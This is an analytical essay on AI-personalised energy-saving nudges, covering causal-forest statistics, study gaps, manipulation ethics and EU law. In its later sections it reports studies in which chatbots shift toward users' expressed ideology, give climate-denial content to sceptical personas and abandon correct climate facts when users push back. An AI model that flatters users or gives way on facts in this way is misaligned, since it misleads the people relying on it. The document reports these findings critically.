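A causal forest automates the search for subgroups. It is a variant of the random forest, which averages many decision trees to predict an outcome, such as the strength of a student's intentions. A causal forest predicts how much a nudge changes those intentions. The traits that predict strong intentions may not predict a large change. For example, women could have stronger intentions than men but respond to a nudge in the same way.

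For the survey, Li and colleagues gave the forest each student's background and beliefs about conservation. Slightly simplified, the method works like this:

1. Predict each student's intention from their traits, and keep only the difference between the prediction and the real answer. This removes variation that has nothing to do with the nudge.
2. Draw a random part of the sample and divide it into two halves.
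3. In the first half, try many ways of splitting the students, such as men and women, or those who spend more and less than 2,000 yuan a month. For each split, compare nudged with un-nudged students on both sides, and choose the split where the effects differ most.
4. Split the resulting groups in the same way until they are small. The sequence of splits is a tree.
5. Estimate the effect in each final group using only the second half of the students. They played no part in choosing the splits, so a split that merely exploited chance gains nothing.
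6. Repeat with new random samples. Li and colleagues grew 10,000 trees.
7. For each student, find the others who most often ended up in the same final group. Compare the nudged and un-nudged students among them, giving more weight to those who shared a group more often. The result is the student's predicted effect.

The predictions will nearly always vary from one student to the next. Athey and Wager (2019) warn in *Estimating Treatment Effects with Causal Forests* that this variation does not by itself show that the predictions are more accurate than predicting the average effect for everyone.

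### Did 98.0% of the students gain?

According to the survey's abstract, nudging increased intentions among 86.9% (for usage statistics) to 98.0% (for statistics with AI suggestions) of participants. The survey could not have measured these increases, because each student rated their intentions only once, after seeing the material for one arm. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (2024), a tutorial on causal forests, explains that researchers observe each participant's outcome but never the treatment's effect on that participant.

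The forest predicted a gain over no nudge for 98.0% of students. The share who gained can be very different, because the forest makes the same prediction for all students with the same traits, even if only some of them gain.

| Students | True effect (unobservable) | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Four | +1 point | +0.3 points |
| Five | 0 | +0.3 points |
| One | −1 point | +0.3 points |
| Average of all ten | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |
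| Share with a gain | 40% | 100% |

The forest's average prediction is exactly right, but it predicts a gain for all ten students, when only four gained and one became less willing. If Li and colleagues had used a cruder model that ignored every trait and predicted the average gain of 0.27 points for everyone, the share of students predicted to gain would have risen to 100%.

The 98.0% figure compares AI suggestions with no nudge, so it also doesn't measure how many students would do better with AI suggestions than with plain usage statistics.

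The 18.0% gain is also a prediction, the forest's largest for any one student. It is 0.65 points, expressed as a percentage of the control group's average. That student's real gain could have been zero or a full point. The largest of many predictions is likely to be too high, because picking the maximum favours overestimates. The largest predicted gain from adding the suggestions to the statistics was 0.26 points.

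Li and colleagues plotted the predictions. Rehill (2024), in *How do applied researchers use the Causal Forest?*, reviewed 133 papers and found that researchers often present their results this way. The plot is useful for seeing what the model predicts, but it doesn't show how many people changed.

There is some evidence that the students responded differently from one another. Li and colleagues ran a calibration test, which checks whether people with larger predicted effects also show larger effects in data held back from the forest. A coefficient of 1 means the predictions vary by the right amount, and 0 means they don't track the real differences at all. The coefficient was 1.19 for AI suggestions compared with no nudge (standard error 0.27) and 0.96 for usage statistics (standard error 0.36). Athey and Wager advised caution about p-values from this kind of test, because the theory to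 justify them was not yet available. The results are still encouraging, but they don't show which traits made the difference.

### Why a difference of 0.02 points can look significant

Li and colleagues then compared the average predictions for different groups. The forest predicted that AI suggestions with statistics would raise men's intentions by 0.32 points and women's by 0.18, compared with no nudge. It predicted a rise of 0.30 points for undergraduates and 0.23 for graduate students.

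Other comparisons covered only the gain from adding suggestions to the statistics. This predicted gain was 0.12 points for students who had never paid an electricity bill in their dormitory and 0.10 for those who had. It was 0.11 for students who walked or cycled around campus and 0.10 for those who used other transport, such as e-bikes. Li and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 for all these differences.

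These p-values are misleading because the predictions all come from one model and share its errors, but the tests treat them as separate measurements of each student's response. For example, a formula could predict 0.12 for everyone who has never paid a bill and 0.10 for everyone who has. Applying it to 1,416 students would give a difference of exactly 0.02 with no variation within either group, so the p-value would be practically zero even if both numbers were guesses.

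The real uncertainty is much larger. The average effects in the survey have a standard error of about 0.04 points. About 70% of the students had paid a bill and 30% had not, so if the data are equally precise for both groups:

Standard error of the difference = 0.04 × √(1/0.70 + 1/0.30) = 0.087 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 0.02 runs from about −0.15 to 0.19. The two nudge arms had about 940 students combined, but would have needed about 140,000 for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small.

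The same calculation gives a p-value of about 0.09 for the difference between men and women and about 0.4 for the difference between undergraduates and graduate students. The gender difference is worth testing again, but the others are almost no evidence that the groups respond differently.

One of the survey's checks on the forest seems to have the same problem. Li and colleagues split the students at the median predicted effect and found that the gain from the AI nudge was 0.28 points larger in the upper half, with an interval from 0.271 to 0.290. By the formula above, the interval should run from about 0.12 to 0.44, which still excludes zero. The reported interval is about as narrow as it would be if they had averaged the predictions themselves. If so, the check is circular, because the upper half of any set of predictions has a higher average than the lower half.

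Even a reliable difference between groups would not necessarily justify tailoring messages to each group. The forest predicted that men would respond more than women to both kinds of nudge, but that the suggestions would add about 0.1 points in every group compared. If that is right, everyone should get the suggestions.

### Why the survey and the trial disagree

In the dormitory trial, Li and colleagues used meta-learners, which combine ordinary prediction models, to estimate what each student would consume under each kind of message. The predicted effect is the difference between two such estimates. Averaged over four meta-learners, 76.7% of students were predicted to consume less with the AI suggestions than with the text report, though this share is again based on predictions rather than observed savings.

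Li and colleagues then compared the quarter of the AI arm with the largest predicted savings with the rest of that arm.

| Trait | Survey: who had larger predicted gains in intention | Trial: who had larger predicted savings |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about conservation | Students with weaker beliefs | Students with stronger beliefs (average score 3.77 against 3.51 for electricity, 3.73 against 3.58 for hot water) |
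| Money | Students who spent less (0.12 points below 1,500 yuan a month, 0.10 above 3,000) | Students with higher budgets (2,520 yuan against 1,840 for electricity, 2,210 against 1,840 for hot water) |

Chance could easily explain the disagreement about money. The survey's difference is only 0.02 points. In the trial, the top quarter for electricity had only about 14 students, so two students with budgets 4,800 yuan above everyone else's would produce the whole gap. The models were also fitted to data from only 169 students.

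How students' beliefs affect their response may also depend on the outcome measured. Committed students have little room to raise their ratings on a five-point scale, whereas a meter has no such limit. A meter also records only what people do, and students who care about conservation may be more likely to follow the tips. Indifferent students can agree to save energy in a survey without having to do anything.

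The choice of outcome could also affect the results for money. The trial measured savings in kilowatt-hours, and students with more money may own more appliances that they can switch off.

A third possibility is that the two studies attracted different kinds of students, since the trial's volunteers agreed to report their consumption every day for nine weeks. But the volunteers don't seem to have been much keener on conservation than the survey's respondents. The average belief score was about 3.58 in the trial's AI arm, compared with 3.57 across the survey's five belief scales. This comparison assumes that Li and colleagues calculated the trial's score as a plain average of the same scales.

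I think it is too early to single out one cause for these numbers, but a trial could separate the possible causes by measuring both intentions and metered use in the same students. It would have to name the traits of interest beforehand and test whether the effect of the message type depends on them. Predicting consumption is not enough, because the best predictor of a student's consumption during the nudges in the dormitory trial was their consumption before them, which identifies heavy users but not the students who respond to nudges.

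### Sceptics and people who are already concerned

Sceptics may respond more to personalised nudges. In the first version of their study of carbon offsets, Maksimenko and colleagues attributed most of the benefit of personalised decoys to sceptical travellers with little trust in offset programmes. This makes sense, because a decoy can't change the choice of committed travellers who would have offset anyway. But the abstract of the revised version no longer mentions sceptical travellers.

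Distrust of offsets is also different from doubt about climate change, since someone who cares about the climate may refuse to buy an offset because they think the scheme is worthless. In the 63-country experiment, fixed messages had little or no effect on people sceptical about climate change. Some AI conversations have since changed sceptics' minds, at least for a while, but the studies recruited only people with doubts or reservations, so they can't show whether sceptics respond more than others.

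Remshard and colleagues screened 2,725 people who had already said they were very concerned about the environment, and invited only the 1,997 who counted as "Alarmed" about climate change. The 550 "Concerned" and 147 "Cautious" people they excluded might have responded more, because they had more room to change, or less, because they had less reason to listen.

Remshard and colleagues also tested whether knowledge of AI or frequency of use explained their chatbot's effects, and found no sign that either did. They tested these as mediators, meaning things the chatbot might change that would in turn change intentions, but a six-minute chat is unlikely to change how often somebody uses AI. It would be more useful to test moderation, which here means whether frequent users respond more to the chatbot than other people do. The researchers did not plan to test this, or whether tenants and people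 without cars gained as much as others from advice adapted to them.

In the experiment with letters from the future, Powdthavee and colleagues recorded parents' income, education and politics, but used them to adjust the average effects. That can make a comparison more precise, but it can't show whether a letter from a parent's own child works better on Democrats than on Republicans. Doudkin and colleagues also used demographic details as controls in their MIT chatbot experiment.

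An average effect near zero could combine gains in some people with losses in others, but these would be hard to detect. With about 500 parents per arm, a test comparing the effect between two equal halves of the sample has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference is at least about d = 0.35, which is larger than most of the average effects in these studies.

### Who is missing from the studies

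Older people are rare in these samples. Both Tsinghua studies included only students, and participants in the letters experiment had to have a child aged 15 or under. Participants in the climate-advice experiment by Remshard and colleagues had a mean age of 39.8, with a standard deviation of 12.9. If their ages followed a bell curve, about 3%, or eight people per arm, were 65 or over. The MIT experiment was open to people aged up to 80, but did not establish whether the older ones responded differently.

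Older people may also be less likely to start a conversation with a chatbot. Remshard and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 58% of Americans under 30 had used ChatGPT, compared with 34% of all adults. An experiment that pays everyone to chat can't show how much this would reduce the benefit in practice.

Poorer households are missing too. A student who spends less than 1,500 yuan a month may be careful with money, but still has a dormitory room and a quota of free electricity. A family struggling to pay for heating might follow saving tips eagerly because it needs the money, or might have nothing left to cut.

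The studies also provide little evidence about people who can't control their energy use, such as tenants whose landlord sets the heating. These tenants could find every tip convincing and still use as much gas as before. The students at Tsinghua had only partial control over their metered use, since two to four of them shared each meter. Li and colleagues asked them how much control they felt they had over the water and energy used in their dormitory, but combined the answer with two others in a scale of self-efficacy. They report only that students with weaker conservation beliefs in general responded more.

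Recruitment makes these gaps worse. Powdthavee and colleagues acknowledge that the parents in their online sample may differ from other parents in their climate attitudes and familiarity with digital media. People who rarely go online are unlikely to join such a study, but they still get an energy bill. A utility could include them by randomising letters across its whole customer list, and could ask a sample of customers beforehand about their age, income and who controls the heating.

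## Manipulation, accuracy and the law

In the European Union, a utility may have an LLM write energy tips from a customer's usage data, and it usually doesn't have to label the tips as AI-written. It has stricter duties if it runs a chatbot, profiles its customers or tries to sell them something. The EU bans manipulation by AI only where it causes significant harm or is likely to, so much of what critics dislike about personalised nudging is legal. In everyday use, wrong advice is probably a bigger problem than manipulation.

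### Respect for differences or hidden influence

In *Personalized Nudging*, the behavioural scientist Stuart Mills argues for tailoring nudges because people differ in what they want and what would help them, so the same nudge for everyone will steer some towards the wrong choice. He distinguishes between personalising the option a nudge promotes and personalising how the nudge promotes it. A utility personalises the option if it suggests draught excluders to a tenant and loft insulation to an owner. It personalises the delivery if it suggests insulation to two owners but writes to one about bills and to the other about grandchildren.

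Tailoring the option is easier to defend than tailoring the delivery, because it gives the tenant advice she can use. When the delivery is tailored, the aim is to find the argument that will persuade her, which may not be the best reason for her to act.

The best-known objection comes from the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who coined the word "hypernudge" in 2017. A hypernudge uses data about a person to change what they see, records their reaction and adjusts again. Yeung argues that this makes it more powerful than a fixed nudge and harder to notice. Asking for consent doesn't solve the problem, because few people read privacy notices and fewer still could predict what a system will do with their data.

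Personalised influence is also harder to contest. If a utility sends a million customers different letters, nobody outside the company knows all of what it is telling them. If the letters were identical, a regulator would need to read only one, and customers could compare theirs with a neighbour's.

How far the objection applies depends on what the AI changes. The Tsinghua dormitory trial came close to Yeung's description, since the LLM updated each student's profile weekly and assessed whether earlier messages had worked. But the students could read each tip and ignore it. The decoy offers that Maksimenko and colleagues tailored to air travellers would be harder to spot. A traveller who sees three carbon offsets can't tell which one the airline added for her, or that other passengers see different ones.

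Mills's argument is also weaker when the benefit goes to somebody else. A tip about the tumble dryer saves its owner money, but a traveller who buys an offset only loses money, so a nudge to buy one helps her pursue her own goals only if she already cares about emissions.

### Do people accept green nudges?

Most people in the available surveys accept green nudges. Grelle, Kuhn and colleagues (2024), in *The role of framing and effort in green nudging acceptance*, described 15 green nudges to German-speaking participants, including vegetarian defaults in canteens. On a scale from 1 to 7, average acceptance was 4.80 among 294 people in the first experiment and 5.37 among 565 in the second. People were less willing to accept a nudge if they thought the behaviour it promoted would take effort.

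In Grelle and colleagues' experiments, people accepted nudges more when the description addressed them as "you" than when it referred to "they", although the difference was significant only in the second experiment (p = 0.008). Participants also thought the nudges addressed to them would be more effective, which may explain the preference. Grelle and colleagues had expected people to prefer nudges aimed at others.

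Addressing the reader as "you" requires no personal data, so this finding is not evidence that people accept profiling. The participants were also young (27 on average), and they judged descriptions of nudges without experiencing them.

*Algorithmic Sustainability or Algorithmic Excess?* (2026) is more critical of personalisation. In its first experiment, 412 people chose between a green product and a cheaper ordinary one in a simulated shop. An AI recommendation made the green choice more likely, but people felt less in control when the recommendation referred to their preferences and past behaviour. In a second experiment with 286 people, green choices rose at first and then declined over several rounds. The paper attributes the decline to moral licensing, in which people who have done something good feel entitled to make less effort afterwards.

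The evidence for both effects is weak. The first experiment varied personalisation through the wording of the recommendation, yet half the participants were supposed to get no recommendation, so it is unclear what personalisation meant for them. In the second, people who started with green choices were more likely to move towards less green ones, but anyone who starts with the greenest option can only move to a less green one. The decline relative to the control group is better evidence, but the paper gives no effect sizes for it.

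### Does disclosure weaken the effect?

Companies might prefer to hide a nudge if telling people about it would stop it working. In the experiments that have tested this, disclosure has usually made little difference:

- The aim. In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues used a default to raise contributions to climate protection. Telling people about the default's influence or its purpose did not noticeably weaken it.
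- The AI source. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed about 1,600 Americans policy messages written by an AI. The messages were about as persuasive with an AI label as without one. This agrees with the conspiracy-belief experiment described earlier.
- The personalisation. Carrella and colleagues (2025) warned people that political adverts matched their personality, and the matched adverts kept their advantage.

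None of these experiments used a personalised energy letter. Disclosure might even make such a letter more effective, because the sham pain treatment and the smoking booklets both worked better when people believed they were personalised.

A utility therefore has little to lose by being open. But if a label doesn't change how a message affects its readers, it also gives them little protection from a misleading one. Disclosure is still useful because it tells customers whom to complain to and what to ask about.

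### What can go wrong in a household letter

An LLM can produce false savings figures, like those in the shower example from the dormitory trial. Adding correct figures together can also mislead readers. If a shorter shower saves 20% of the energy and a cooler one saves 10%, doing both saves 28%, not 30%, because the cooler water saves 10% of the remaining 80%.

Advice can also fail to fit the home. Suppose a utility's records are right 95% of the time on each of four facts, such as whether the household rents, how it heats, and whether it has a dryer and a car. If the errors are independent, all four facts would be right for 81% of homes (0.95⁴). About one household in five would get a letter based on at least one wrong fact, although many of these errors wouldn't affect the advice.

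Guessing people's opinions from demographic data is even riskier. *How Large Language Models Systematically Misrepresent American Climate Opinions* (2025) compared the answers of 978 survey respondents with those of six LLMs given the respondents' demographic profiles. The LLMs' answers varied less than the respondents' answers, and the errors depended on combinations of traits. A utility that uses an LLM to infer from age, sex and race whether a customer cares about the climate will often choose the wrong argument.

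Energy data is also sensitive, because half-hourly meter readings can show when people get up, when the home is empty and sometimes whether someone uses medical equipment at night. A letter with the line "you were away last week" may be accurate and still alarm its reader.

A sponsor's financial interest can also bias the nudges. A utility that earns commission on heat pumps, for example, has a reason to recommend them in homes where insulation should come first. Personalisation makes this bias hard to detect, because each recommendation comes with reasons that seem to suit the household.

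The same methods can also discourage pro-environmental choices. A gas supplier could put customers off heat pumps by writing to a parent about the noise and to a pensioner about the price. The assistant that Yazan and colleagues tested did something similar when it argued against a flood barrier.

### Chatbots that favour what already exists

A chatbot can steer people away from green choices even if nobody intends it to. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada studied this in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026). Status quo bias is a preference for whatever already exists.

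ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes the controlled part of the study, which used 24 policy dilemmas. In one, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, at a cost of 1% of their emissions savings. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented each plan once as new and once as an existing policy:

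24 dilemmas × 100 trade-offs × 2 framings × 6 chatbots = 28,800 responses

The chatbots favoured going ahead about 70% of the time if the plan already existed and 34% of the time if it was new. The study also reports that the odds were 7.5 times higher for existing plans. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, turned this into "7.5 times more likely", but 70% is only about twice 34%. Odds are the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no, so they exaggerate differences between common events:

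Existing plan: 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33

New plan: 0.34 / 0.66 = 0.52

Ratio of the odds = 2.33 / 0.52 = 4.5

The published ratio is higher still, probably because the statistical model compares the two framings within similar cases instead of using the overall averages.

This bias can help or hinder climate policy. In the turbine example, it led a chatbot to defend an existing rule that reduces emissions savings, but it could equally lead one to defend an existing carbon tax. Wynes and colleagues are worried because most of what exists today has high emissions.

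People have similar biases, but LLMs may have them more strongly. PsyPost describes a separate study of moral dilemmas in which LLMs preferred inaction more strongly than humans did. The Daily Climate's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises an earlier comparison of four chatbots, which found that they consistently proposed incremental solutions.

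The evidence on household advice is more mixed. The Waterloo researchers put 7,548 questions about cars, recipes, heating and policy to at least six models each, for a total of 54,888 prompts. They found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes or heating advice. Of the recipes, 40% were vegetarian or vegan, and 21% of the heating advice recommended heat pumps. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to someone whose old car was electric, a result the researchers call tentative. That advice could also be sensible, since the person may already have a charger at home.

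According to the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), chatbots recommended electric cars at a lower rate than people were already buying them in almost every jurisdiction. Wynes suggests asking a chatbot to make the case for something new. A utility could add that request to its chatbot's instructions and check whether the recommendations change.

### Chatbots that give way on climate facts

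LLMs also adapt to what users seem to believe. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026) put questions from German environmental surveys to 31 models. The answers were often green, but shifted towards the ideology a user expressed. For *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025), investigators from the campaign group Global Witness posed to chatbots as two people, one who trusted scientists and one who didn't. Chatbots gave climate denial content to the one who didn't.

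In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London presented a larger test, *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, at the COP31 climate conference in Turkey. *AI gets climate science right* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that the researchers tested up to 33 models.

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Textbook-style climate questions (best models) | 88–96% |
| Whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim (best models) | 71–77% |
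| Whether two policies together achieve more, less or the same as their separate effects (average) | 33.8% |

The last task has three possible answers, so guessing would get about 33% right. Household advice often raises the same kind of question, such as how much a heat pump will save after the owner has insulated the loft.

Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. A utility that checks its messages only in English would miss some of the errors in the messages it sends in other languages.

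The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first by disagreeing, then by claiming expertise and finally by inventing evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some endorsed the false claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Heath (2026), in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points.

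UNESCO's lead author, Leona Verdadero, told UN News that models reverse their answer in eight out of ten cases when a user pushes back. In the article, that figure covers only the answers that changed, about eight in ten of which did so at the first objection. If accuracy fell by 33 points over the whole series of challenges, about 26 answers in 100 would have changed at the first objection. This is still a serious fault, because a customer who wrongly insists that leaving the heating on all night saves energy might get a chatbot to agree.

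A letter avoids this particular problem because nobody can argue with it, so letters and chatbots need different checks.

### The EU's rules on AI

The AI Act is the EU's main law on AI, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that it bans. The two that matter for nudges are harmful manipulation and deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, such as age, disability or poverty. Both bans have applied since February 2025.

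Under Article 5 of the Act, manipulation is illegal only if all of these conditions hold:

- The AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- They materially distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision, or the operator intends them to.
- The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

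A tip about washing at a lower temperature falls far short of significant harm. A letter that frightened a frail pensioner into turning off the heating in January might meet that threshold, because the cold could make them ill. But requiring significant harm excludes most of what worries Yeung, such as small influences on millions of people who don't notice them.

Article 50 of the Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires disclosure but, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss, "does not restrict what AI can be used for". A company that provides a chatbot must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. According to Lexology's *European Commission Publishes Final Guidelines on AI Transparency Obligations*, the company does not have to tell them if this is obvious from the context.

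Providers of AI systems that generate text must also add marks that software can detect. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text written by its model Claude. According to the European Commission, companies that use AI must label AI-written text published on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it or taken editorial control. There is no general duty to label AI-written text, as the Romanian newspaper Capital also reports in *Firmele nu trebuie să eticheteze automat textele realizate cu AI*.

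The EU amended the Act in 2026 but left the ban on manipulation in place. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, reports that members approved the changes by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amendments postponed some obligations and banned "nudification" apps from December 2026.

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July 2026. In the accompanying decision, it said that they would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were ready (European Commission, 2026). The guidelines are not binding, but Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* notes that they are meant to shape how national authorities enforce the rules.

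### Profiling and green claims

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) matters more for personalised letters than the AI Act does. The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, interests or economic situation. An LLM that infers from someone's meter data that they worry about bills is profiling them.

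Profiling is legal if the company has a valid basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the customer's rights don't outweigh. The company must explain what it does with the data, collect no more than it needs and keep the data accurate. Customers can object at any time to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Health data gets extra protection, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that this kind of protection also covers information that reveals sensitive facts indirectly. Meter data that suggests someone uses a dialysis machine could therefore be protected as health data.

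The GDPR also restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Choosing an energy tip is very unlikely to have such effects, but setting a customer's tariff or cutting off their supply could.

Consumer law applies when a message promotes a product. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans false or deceptive claims that are likely to change an average consumer's decision to buy, and bans hiding the commercial purpose of a message. The invented popularity figures in the hotel experiment by Halimeh and colleagues would be legally risky on a real booking site.

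Stricter rules on green claims have applied since 27 September 2026. Companies may no longer call a product "eco-friendly" or make similar vague claims unless they can demonstrate recognised excellent environmental performance. They also may not claim that a product is carbon neutral on the basis of emissions offsets. A separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive, would have required companies to have such claims verified in advance, but negotiations broke down in June 2025.

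### A utility that sends AI-written tips

Suppose a utility in an EU country uses an LLM to write monthly tips from each customer's meter data and offers a chatbot for questions. The table shows how the rules probably apply.

| What the utility does | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Sends a letter with AI-written tips on washing and heating | Allowed, with no general duty to label it as AI-written |
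| Lets customers discuss the tips with a chatbot | Allowed, but users must know it is an AI unless that is obvious |
| Uses meter data to build a profile | Allowed with a valid legal basis, and the utility must tell customers |
| Recommends its own heat pumps | Allowed if the commercial purpose is clear, but customers can stop profiling for marketing |
| Inflates savings to sell a heat pump | Illegal if it is likely to affect the decision to buy |
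| Calls a gas tariff carbon neutral because of offsets | Illegal since September 2026 |
| Frightens ill or indebted customers into turning off the heating | Probably illegal under the AI Act if it is likely to cause significant harm |

It is unclear whether the utility would count as a provider, and share the duty to mark the text, if it builds its own system on another company's LLM. Some marks may disappear when the utility prints the letter.

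The same tips could need a label if the utility published them on its website, because energy saving is arguably a matter of public interest. A tip that invents a saving may not break consumer law if it only recommends shorter showers, since the customer isn't buying anything. A regulator could disagree, especially if the letter is meant to keep the customer from switching supplier. The GDPR's accuracy rule covers a wrong fact about the customer, but it is less clear that it covers a wrong estimate of what a tip would save.

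### Safeguards that someone can check

A promise to use AI responsibly is hard to verify, but a regulator or an outside researcher could check four safeguards.

The utility should log every message, with the model version, instructions and personal data used to generate it. An auditor could then look for patterns that no single customer can see, such as more expensive recommendations in richer postcodes. The log would itself contain personal data, so the utility should restrict access to it and delete it after a fixed period.

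People should also review a random sample of the letters. If reviewers read 300 and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 letters in a million (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number read). Reading 3,000 without finding one lowers the limit to about 0.1%. At two minutes each, this takes 100 hours, or about US$2,000 at the wage of US$20 an hour assumed earlier. Ordinary software should calculate the savings and insert them into the text, so that reviewers can concentrate on whether the advice makes sense.

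Customers should be able to opt out of personalisation with one click and still get the standard letter. An opt-out that also removes the usage report penalises people for protecting their data. The utility should publish how many people opt out, since a rising number would be an early sign that customers find the letters intrusive.

Finally, the utility should keep sending a good fixed letter to a random group of customers. With a million customers, a 10% group would have 100,000 households, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about d = 0.009. Assuming the standard deviation of electricity use is half the average, that is about 0.5% of average consumption. The same comparison can also reveal a conflict of interest, because personalised letters that sell more of the utility's heat pumps but save no more energy than the fixed letter are working as advertising.
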